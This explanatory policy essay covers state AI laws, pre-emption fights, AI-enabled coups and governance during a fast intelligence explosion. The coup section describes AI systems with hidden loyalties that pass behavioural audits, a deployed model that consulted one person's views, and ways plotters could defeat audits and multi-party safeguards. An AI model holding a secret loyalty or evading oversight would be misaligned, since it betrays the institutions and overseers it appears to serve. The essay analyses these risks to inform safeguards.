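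The outcome in Illinois doesn't look like simple capture by industry, because TechNet failed to remove the audits, OpenAI didn't get its liability shield, and SB 315 expressly preserves people's remedies under other laws. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab raised a subtler worry, telling Schweikert that modest standards like these could become the long-term norm. Companies that built their compliance systems around one text will have a good reason to defend it against anything stricter.

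Not every failed bill reflects a shortage of drafters. HB 286's author, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had worked in technology sales at Google, and his bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and better drafting would probably not have saved it. Fiefia went on to defeat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to try again, and a Senate seat may help him.

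The states probably have fewer than one independent expert per active bill, though nobody has counted. The shortage is less serious for definitions and reporting duties, which a new sponsor can copy. It looks worse for audit standards and enforcement, where Illinois has created jobs that hardly anyone has done before.

### Could Congress void the state laws?

Congress can override state law by passing a federal statute (pre-emption), so it could undo a year's work on a state bill.

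The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act could conflict with federal regulation. None of these attempts produced a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to pre-empt state law.

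Legal threats may still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version removed many testing requirements.

Congress, unlike the president, could block state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states objected. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 315.

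On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party takes control of both chambers in January 2027.

A floor would create its own drafting problem. Suppose a federal law requires incident reports within 48 hours and an audit every two years. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would be weaker than the federal one, but its annual audit would be stronger. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, Illinois would lose its deadline and keep its audit, but if they compared the laws as a whole, it could keep or lose both.

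SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the emergency agency has designated, but only if those rules include equivalent audits and incident reporting. The act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't write its own version, which is the kind of preemption the state fears from Congress.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about 94% of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA projects using its own assumptions. The argument is currently weak for frontier developers, because the three state laws are so similar that a company could meet every reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one. It would be stronger if states began to require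 different audits.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, Butler did not expect one, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If they are right, Illinois's registration rules will be in force throughout 2027, but Congress could still replace the audit duty before the first audit. Even then, the people who found the faults in the state laws would be useful to whoever drafts a federal law.

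## Who is working to prevent AI-enabled coups?

A law on AI audits is only useful while courts can enforce it and the government obeys the courts. After an AI-enabled coup, the person in charge might not need to obey anyone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how such a coup could happen. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to carry one out.

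### Why coups need people

Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and some involved very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Even these coups depended on many people, because the rest of the army had to stand aside. In a mature democracy, soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect one another to do the same, so ten plotters would probably have to fight everyone else.

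It's also hard to keep a secret among many people. Suppose a plot needs 40 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If the plot needs only four officers, the chance is about 66%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so a large plot would be more likely to stay secret than in this example, but needing fewer people still lowers the risk of exposure.

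Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse to cooperate even with a dictator. Forethought worries that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to him alone. This could happen openly. In one invented scenario, an army rushes to buy robots because of tensions with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for robots that obey him would not seem strange.

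An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. Forethought thinks this person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. In April 2025 it described the deception that researchers had trained into models as basic and easy to discover. That description is already out of date. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, from 2026, reports that demonstration models with hidden loyalties can pass audits that test only their outward behaviour. It also mentions a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this behaviour, and it falls far short of a coup.

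A third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI systems replaced most of their researchers, perhaps only a few executives or officials would know what the best model could do. They could use it to keep auditors with weaker tools from finding a hidden loyalty, so the dangers reinforce one another.

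These coup scenarios depend on AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. AI systems with open or hidden loyalties would also need a role in the army or government. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Fielding a whole army of such weapons would take longer.

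### Safeguards

Forethought proposes many safeguards, and most of them need the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what models may help with | Make models refuse to assist a coup or tamper with another model's loyalties | AI developers |
| Audits | Find hidden loyalties before an army or ministry uses a model | Developers, who must give access, and independent auditors |
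| Approval by several parties | Stop one person from commanding a large robot force or using an unrestricted model alone | Armed forces and developers |
| Shared access | Let several institutions use the strongest models, so they can check one another | Developers and governments |
| AI that follows the law | Make systems refuse illegal orders | Developers, and the government departments that buy from them |
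| Whistleblower protection | Let employees report a plot safely | Legislatures and developers |
| Terms in government contracts | Set limits on use that neither side can change alone | Government departments and developers |

It is easy to write rules for how models should handle blatant requests for help with a coup, but such help can also look like ordinary work. Someone looking for a security flaw, for example, may want to fix it or exploit it. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions. A single request to summarise a judge's career means little, but 400 requests covering every judge who might hear a case against the president would warrant follow-up.

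The quality of an audit is limited by the auditor's access to the model's internal workings and training records. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes, as a fallback, that an internal team do the deeper audit. But that team works for the executives who would be most likely to benefit from a hidden loyalty, so its members would need protection from dismissal.

Requiring several people to approve an order offers less protection if they all rely on the same AI for advice. If five generals must approve any order to deploy robots in the capital, and all five ask the same AI whether the order is legal, their approvals all depend on that AI's opinion. Buying weapons from several companies has the same weakness if the companies all used one developer's AI to design the weapons, so Forethought wants the AI to come from several developers too.

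The hardest questions are about AI that follows the law. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* asks whether a model should refuse an order that looks valid if it expects a court to strike the order down. Refusing too often would take decisions away from an elected government, but a model that obeys any order that looks official would offer no protection against a coup. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law first, then give only legal orders.

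Forethought finds contracts between governments and AI companies especially promising because they are fairly easy to negotiate and would address much of the risk. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, although it can look for a more obliging supplier. In mid-2026, Longview Philanthropy was still looking for people to work out what companies should refuse to supply to governments, so these terms seem to need a lot more work.

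A determined leader could also remove many of the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. This is persuasive about opportunists, but against someone who plans for years, the safeguards would mainly cause delay and alert other people, who would then have to act.

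### Counting the people

According to 80,000 Hours' 2025 profile of extreme power concentration, a "few dozen people" at a handful of organisations were working on the risk, and even fewer were doing so full-time. In 2026, a researcher at a group in the field estimated that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time.

Both figures could be right. If 36 people worked on the problem, 12 of them full-time and 24 for one day a week, they would total 12 + 4.8 = 16.8 FTE. The two lists of organisations also differ. 80,000 Hours names six that have worked on the problem or taken an interest in it, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI and Forethought itself. The later estimate refers mainly to Forethought and two small groups that aren't on that list, one of them a startup called Formation Research.

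Both figures cover work on extreme power concentration, which could also happen without a coup if a company became so rich that it could ignore governments, or if people could no longer work out what was going on. The number of people working on coups must therefore be smaller. Neither estimate comes with a list of names, and neither author is disinterested. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, so the two most prominent claims of neglect share an author.

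80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on the subject in September 2025, worth $4 million. This was probably the programme that the Future of Life Institute describes in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It offered up to $4 million in 2024 and funded 13 projects. Many have little to do with coups. One builds a system for paying news organisations and other data providers each time an AI company queries their content. At least three are closer to the subject: an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, a study by Formation Research of how a regime could become permanent, and a review of mass-surveillance laws. If these three received grants of average size, they got at most about $920,000 in total.

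*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers a three-part definition to settle which scenarios belong to the problem and which matter most. A broader definition that included ordinary corporate power would cover plenty of work. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* lists eight projects chosen from 201 applicants, including one on the political economy of military AI and others on startups and collusion in the energy market. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes funding for policy research, journalism and community groups that is more than four times the size of the 2024 programme. Many people evidently want to study AI and power, and some of the fund's 193 unsuccessful applicants might be willing to study coups.

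### Who has joined since

Longview Philanthropy's funding call, which closed on 2 July 2026, is the biggest sign of change. It covered twelve areas, including hidden loyalties, autonomous weapons, surveillance and the oversight of government AI. A typical grant would be between $100,000 and $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and individuals could apply separately for money to retrain. If Longview funded one project in each area at $500,000 a year, the total would be $6 million a year, more than the whole earlier programme. But people hired with new grants need time to gain experience, and Longview wrote in the call that "not enough people work on it directly".

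Formation Research has moved towards technical work. Its founder, Alfie Lamerton, explains in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that he proposed a six-week pilot after Forethought published its report. Forethought put him in touch with other researchers, and a few months later they had test models with hidden loyalties for auditors to practise on. Formation Research has also published a survey of the threats from power concentration and was recruiting a founding team of machine-learning researchers. Lamerton wrote that very few people were working on hidden loyalties.

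MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, now also has a stream on hidden loyalties, described in its *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*. These are real additions, but they involve the same few people. Lamerton got his project from Forethought's report, and he now mentors newcomers.

A modest standard would be three independent auditors for each of five leading developers, and two officials in each of five large democracies who could write and check contracts for military AI. That makes 25 people, about twice the estimated dozen, and the total excludes anyone working on whistleblower laws or on how AI should interpret illegal orders. The niche is understaffed by this standard, though the evidence is weaker for the contract officials because defence ministries may employ suitable people whom no outsider has counted.

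### Does ordinary work on democracy count?

This niche would be crowded if we counted everyone who helps prevent coups or has written about concentrated power. Judges, election officials and army instructors were preventing coups long before anyone worried about AI. On AI specifically, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) points out that many scholars of political economy and AI safety have already written about concentrated power.

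Singh, a scholar cited by 80,000 Hours, treats coups as coordination games in which plotters succeed by preventing everyone else from organising against them. Military units try to guess what the others will do, and may give in if they think the coup has already succeeded. This helps explain why a shared AI adviser would be dangerous, since whoever controlled it could tell every officer that resistance was hopeless. Forethought also received comments from Erica De Bruin, whose research on coups supplied the examples from Dahomey and Ghana.

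Many existing protections assume that people will carry out orders. A military academy that teaches officers to refuse illegal commands does less good if the army replaces most of those officers with software. Parliamentary defence committees and government inspectors would still be important because they have legal powers that nonprofits lack, but they may not know how to tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

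It therefore makes sense to count people by the tasks they can do. A committee lawyer who spends half her week on the command rules for military robots counts as 0.5 FTE, even if she has never heard of Forethought. A historian of the Roman Republic probably doesn't count, although his knowledge might be useful to the lawyer.

### Is the risk as great as AI takeover?

Some argue that AI-enabled coups are comparable to AI takeover but more neglected. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first among the world's problems, and Lamerton notes that it has ranked extreme power concentration second since 2025.

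In both dangers, AI becomes much more capable than people and then helps to seize power, either for itself or for whoever controls it. Forethought adds that coups would be a risk whether or not developers learned to align AI with human goals. Someone could align AI with his own goals if they succeeded, and if they failed without realising it, a plotter might use a system that later turned on him.

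Risks can be similar in structure but differ in probability. Longview Philanthropy admits it lacks detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay distributed: AI may not become capable enough to concentrate it, voters, courts and rival companies will try hard to keep the power they have, and plotters may avoid relying on AI for fear that it is misaligned.

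*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how that power becomes harmful and why people can't correct it. Forethought and 80,000 Hours give two reasons people might be unable to correct it. Strikes would have no effect if AI did the work, and AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. These reasons explain why a successful coup might last, but not how likely one is.

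The comparison also depends on values. 80,000 Hours concedes that people might live comfortably under a small ruling group, though it doesn't find this very reassuring. Someone who cares mainly about human survival could reasonably rank AI takeover well above AI-enabled coups, while someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction might rank the two about equally.

The claim about neglect is stronger but probably exaggerated. The 2025 headcount was about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, against a few dozen people on power concentration. Some technical work helps with both problems, though, because an audit for hidden goals can find goals that arose by accident or were planted. If 5% of those 600 worked on such audits, they would add 30 FTEs and perhaps double the number of people helping. They would need some extra skills because a human saboteur may know how the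 audit works. But a hidden loyalty has a beneficiary auditors can look for, which an accidental goal may not have.

AI safety leaders' enthusiasm for the subject is not very good evidence of its importance. In comments on *Survey of AI safety*, one reader complained that widely read memos by prominent people had promoted "AI enabled human takeovers" as a priority at the event where the survey took place. Someone replied, agreeing that some talks and popular memos had emphasised the risk and that some people had read the memos before answering, but doubting that they had much influence.

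### Could concentrated power make us safer?

There is a serious case for letting fewer people control advanced AI. A single developer would have no competitors to race, so it could spend longer on safety. If only a few people could use a model that designs pathogens, a terrorist would have more trouble getting it. And if one country held all the power, great-power war would no longer be a risk.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safety could reduce these dangers without a dictator. It also worries that during the transition, governments would take bigger risks to avoid losing if they thought the winner would control everything. It remains unsure whether concentrating power would make other AI risks better or worse overall.

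Forethought gives a more practical answer, that access can go to selected groups instead of to one person or everybody. A dangerous cyber model could go first to the people who protect important computer systems, with several institutions watching how they used it. Parliamentarians from all the main parties could have AI advisers built on the best strategic models, while weapons research stayed inside government under more than one overseer. Anthropic did part of this in 2026 when it restricted its Mythos model and let selected companies use it to strengthen their defences. That was probably sensible, but Anthropic alone chose which companies got the protection.

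Safeguards against one possible coup plotter can help another. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for a president to take over the company's models. Forethought proposes involving the legislature, courts and outside auditors as well as the executive branch. This would be slower and more frustrating for everyone, including people with good intentions.

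### Giving people ideas

Research describing how a coup might work could inspire someone to try it. 80,000 Hours takes this risk seriously and adds that loud warnings could start a scramble for power among people who expect their rivals to seize it. Those who would gain from concentrated power may also organise against the safeguards once they hear about them.

The usual defence of publishing is that ambitious leaders already know the value of loyal subordinates, while defenders need to know what to prevent. This justifies a general warning that armies shouldn't make robots loyal to one person much better than it justifies a detailed plan. 80,000 Hours prefers work that a power-seeker would find hard to use, such as audits and transparency rules, and suggests the milder term "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Longview Philanthropy excludes partisan projects and asks applicants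 how others might misuse their results. It warns that even tools for checking a model's integrity could help a state control how companies train their models.

These precautions are reasonable, but they make the field harder to enter. A newcomer can't easily show good judgement about sensitive research without first doing some. Work on contracts, whistleblower protection and audit access is a safer place to begin because it mostly requires knowing how an institution works.

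### Powers for an emergency

People who plan for AI emergencies want an official with the power to act within hours, but that power could also help the official carry out a coup. Forethought warns that a war, pandemic or natural disaster could prompt a head of state to deploy AI systems under emergency powers with little outside scrutiny. In one of its scenarios, the head of state secretly causes the emergency with a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign country.

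Even a power to switch things off can be dangerous. For example, a law might let a president order any data centre to disconnect a customer suspected of running a rogue AI agent. During a disputed election, she could use it against the companies that host the electoral commission's records and two newspapers. If a court ruled the order illegal three weeks later, she might already have taken the oath for another term.

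Requiring several approvals need not cause long delays. Suppose five officials from different institutions each have an independent 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour. The chance of reaching at least three is about 94%, which is higher than the 80% chance of reaching one particular official. The chance of reaching all five is only 33%, so a rule requiring unanimity would often prevent approval within the hour. These figures assume that the phone network is working and that the five officials don't all depend on the president for their jobs.

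The law could also distinguish between stopping AI systems and deploying them. An official who can shut down a rogue AI agent for 48 hours doesn't need the power to deploy robots in the streets. Powers should expire automatically, as Pennsylvania's emergency declarations do after 21 days, although a shorter limit of 48 hours would be better for shutting down a newspaper's website. Longview Philanthropy suggests treating the logs of government AI systems as official records, which would help courts find out what the systems had done.

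Little of the identifiable work covers both problems. The Future of Life Institute funded a review of surveillance laws that draws on research into emergency powers and terrorism and looks for weaknesses that could allow abuse. Emergency planners could do some of this by adding a coup to their exercises. A duty desk that reports only to the head of government is useless if that person is the suspect. The duty officer would also need phone numbers for a judge and the leaders of the legislature, and a legal right to call them.

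## Which governance questions would a fast intelligence explosion raise?

Officials with emergency powers over AI still need to know roughly what the systems can do. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do the research, officials' last briefing could be badly out of date within weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They list decisions that people would face in quick succession, from how to control new weapons to how to divide resources in space.

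### The feedback loop

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems help find better algorithms, the algorithms produce more capable systems, and those systems do more of the next round of research. The loop could also run through chip-making, but new factories take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on software. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

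By one estimate, OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person one working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and it could be ten times too high or too low.

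Even 20 million researchers might not speed things up for long, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues call software quality A and assume that the amount of automated research rises in proportion to it. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Averages from past AI research are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of today's progress then takes five weeks. If β were larger than λ by the same amount, the doublings would take 4.5, 5.9 and 7.7 months, and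 progress would gradually slow.

The data don't settle which case is right. The averages come from three fields of AI research, and for two of those fields the 90% range includes values at which progress slows. Companies were also adding compute rapidly in those years, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. The 17 months are counted only from the point when AI does all the research.

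Full automation wouldn't remove the delay from training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI takes three months, there are only four a year, however good the researchers are. But if those four generations improved on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total improvement in a year would still be 1,024-fold.

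### How strong is the loop now?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *When AI builds itself* and a later post. It reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its AI research that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The second figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and neither figure measures speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work.

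OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure how much research the agents produced. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

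Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, and calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave no help at the start of that period and Anthropic's engineers now work four times as fast, as they reported in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 is roughly 4). To reach the 15% threshold, the engineers would have to work more than nine times as fast as they did without AI.

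An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each recent point would then be worth more than 17%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, two of them add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

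AI agents may also be good only at the easy parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that help pick the low-hanging apples. METR ran a related test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models that started from a late version of this work and could spend up to $10,000 made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the improvements.

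### What would companies have to report?

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI systems that developers use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report. A company could therefore automate a large part of its research without outsiders noticing.

This question has attracted the most identifiable work of any here. Alan Chan of GovAI and four co-authors published *Measuring AI R&D Automation* in March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, would like companies to report, among other things, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The September paper by Chan and colleagues proposes standardised reports to governments and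 outside auditors. These reports would also cover incidents and the use of AI in important research decisions.

One of the cheapest proposals is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If a manager answered 5%, 60% and 100% respectively, a shortage of compute would be holding the research back, and 20 million AI researchers would help much less than their number suggests. Companies might not want rivals to read their answers, but they could share them with a regulator in confidence.

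The law would also need clear definitions. According to the METR note, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. If a statute used the phrase without defining it, one company could honestly report that recursive self-improvement had started years ago while another reported that it was still far off.

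### Who could order a slowdown?

Some of the companies' leaders now say that AI progress may need to slow down. After the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI promised to match it. Both have accepted independent evaluators, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

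It is unclear what other staff or money followed the letter and the essay. The safety researcher Paul Christiano announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported this two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Finding the evaluators alone would be a large commitment for a small field. If five developers each took in four, the field would need 20 people who understood frontier research and didn't depend on those developers for their careers.

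An evaluator can report that research is accelerating, but someone else needs the authority to slow it down. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider setting conditions for continued development, such as closely monitoring automated research or limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They also want governments, developers and data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs. These proposals leave open which office would give the order. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written power could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

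Choosing the measurement that would trigger the order is just as hard. If a law required a slowdown once AI did half of a company's research, a company at 49% could stay below the threshold by hiring people to check AI-written code and counting their hours as human research. A visible acceleration would also be an unreliable trigger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics, which exceeds 1 when improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast for other reasons.

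Coding tests could also give a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve rapidly at work computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at everything else. A government would probably need several measurements and an official with permission to act when they disagree.

### How could institutions decide in weeks?

Laws can fall behind even at the present pace of AI progress. Illinois signed its AI law in July 2026, but the audit duties take effect 18 months later, in January 2028. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that period (4.5 doublings). An AI system that could do one day's work when the law was signed would be followed by one that could do 23 working days' work, or about a month's, when the audit duties took effect.

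The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes a steady doubling time. Chan and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months for the early trend and about three months since 2024. Over 18 months, these rates would give a 6-fold and a 64-fold increase. A self-sustaining loop would shorten the doubling time during that period, while a shortage of chips could lengthen it. Task length also isn't a direct measure of danger, so a 23-fold increase by the time the audits begin wouldn't mean that AI is 23 times as dangerous.

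MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. Ordinary procedure would suffer too. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a 90-day public consultation would span as much progress as 900 days do today, or about two and a half years.

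Chan and colleagues recommend safe ways to use AI in government and emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress. They also recommend war games. Existing ones include Intelligence Rising and an exercise by the AI Futures Project. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

These measures would help officials understand a situation faster, but officials would still need legal authority to act. A legislature could grant it in advance, for example by letting a regulator limit automated research for 60 days after two specified measurements crossed set thresholds. The limit would lapse unless legislators voted to extend it. Acting in advance would also give legislators time to debate the thresholds before anyone reached them.

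### Who would control a centralised project?

A government may take over AI development if it thinks companies or rival countries are moving too fast. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people in every cognitive area. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to examine how to reduce the dangers if such a project happens, but takes no position on whether it is wise.

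The Defense Production Act may already give the US president the legal power to centralise frontier AI development. It lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Read literally, it might allow the president to reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

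Hastings-Woodhouse's main safeguard is a board of technical experts. Congress would give the board binding authority over new training runs and over wider permissions for AI systems. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause. The board would also limit what the project's automated researchers could do, with more oversight as they sped up the work.

Warnings would have to reach the board quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

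A fast intelligence explosion could leave too little time to test new models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules in 2025 required new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic required them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. At the tenfold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, effective compute doubles about every 110 days. If progress became ten times as fast, testers following OpenAI's rule would have about 11 days. The board approving new models would then need many more testers or have to rely on old results.

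A board can't restrain a president who is free to replace its members, so the rules for appointing the board matter as much as its powers. The same concern applies to preventing coups. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. A RAND paper, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 473*, makes a broader case for keeping options open and recommends that the United States spend money on this now. A project that had absorbed most of the country's compute and researchers would be difficult to reverse.

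### Who would own the new resources?

Compute would probably be the most valuable resource on Earth in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many people within and between countries. That would make it harder for one company or state to keep all the gains.

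They also want work to start on property claims in space, which could become valuable if AI made it much cheaper to build there. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company mines. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own the space resources they extract.

Competition for sites in space is a remote problem for now, but it would become urgent if machines there could build more machines. If one company's equipment doubled every year and a rival arrived three years later with the same starting equipment, the first company would have eight times as much. Under a first-come, first-served rule, it could claim most of the best sites before the rival had really started. Countries could instead agree that early claims expire after 20 years, which would be easier while none of them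 knew who would be first.

Space lawyers have much of the training for this work, but few have an obvious reason to study AI forecasts. Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, is one of the few identifiable groups that connect space law with AI forecasting. The proposal to begin designing institutions is still far from a draft treaty.

### How should people treat AI systems that might matter morally?

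Nobody knows whether AI systems have, or could have, experiences that would make it wrong to mistreat them. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the rights of digital beings among the subjects that need new institutions early. In 2025, Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models, but the programme gives them no legal standing, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the findings.

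The number of AI systems makes protecting them harder than extending an existing law. A developer might run 20 million copies of one system, and a court might decide that each deserves some protection. If every copy could vote, the developer could win elections by buying chips to run more copies. Officials would also lose their main way of containing a dangerous copy if nobody could stop one without its consent.

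A narrower rule could let officials pause the copies but require the developer to keep the model and each copy's records, so that a court could later order the developer to restart them. This would take modest storage because identical copies can share one set of model weights. The rule would protect the systems from irreversible deletion without requiring anyone to settle the philosophical questions first. It wouldn't prevent any suffering while the systems were working.

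### Could AI advisers answer these questions later?
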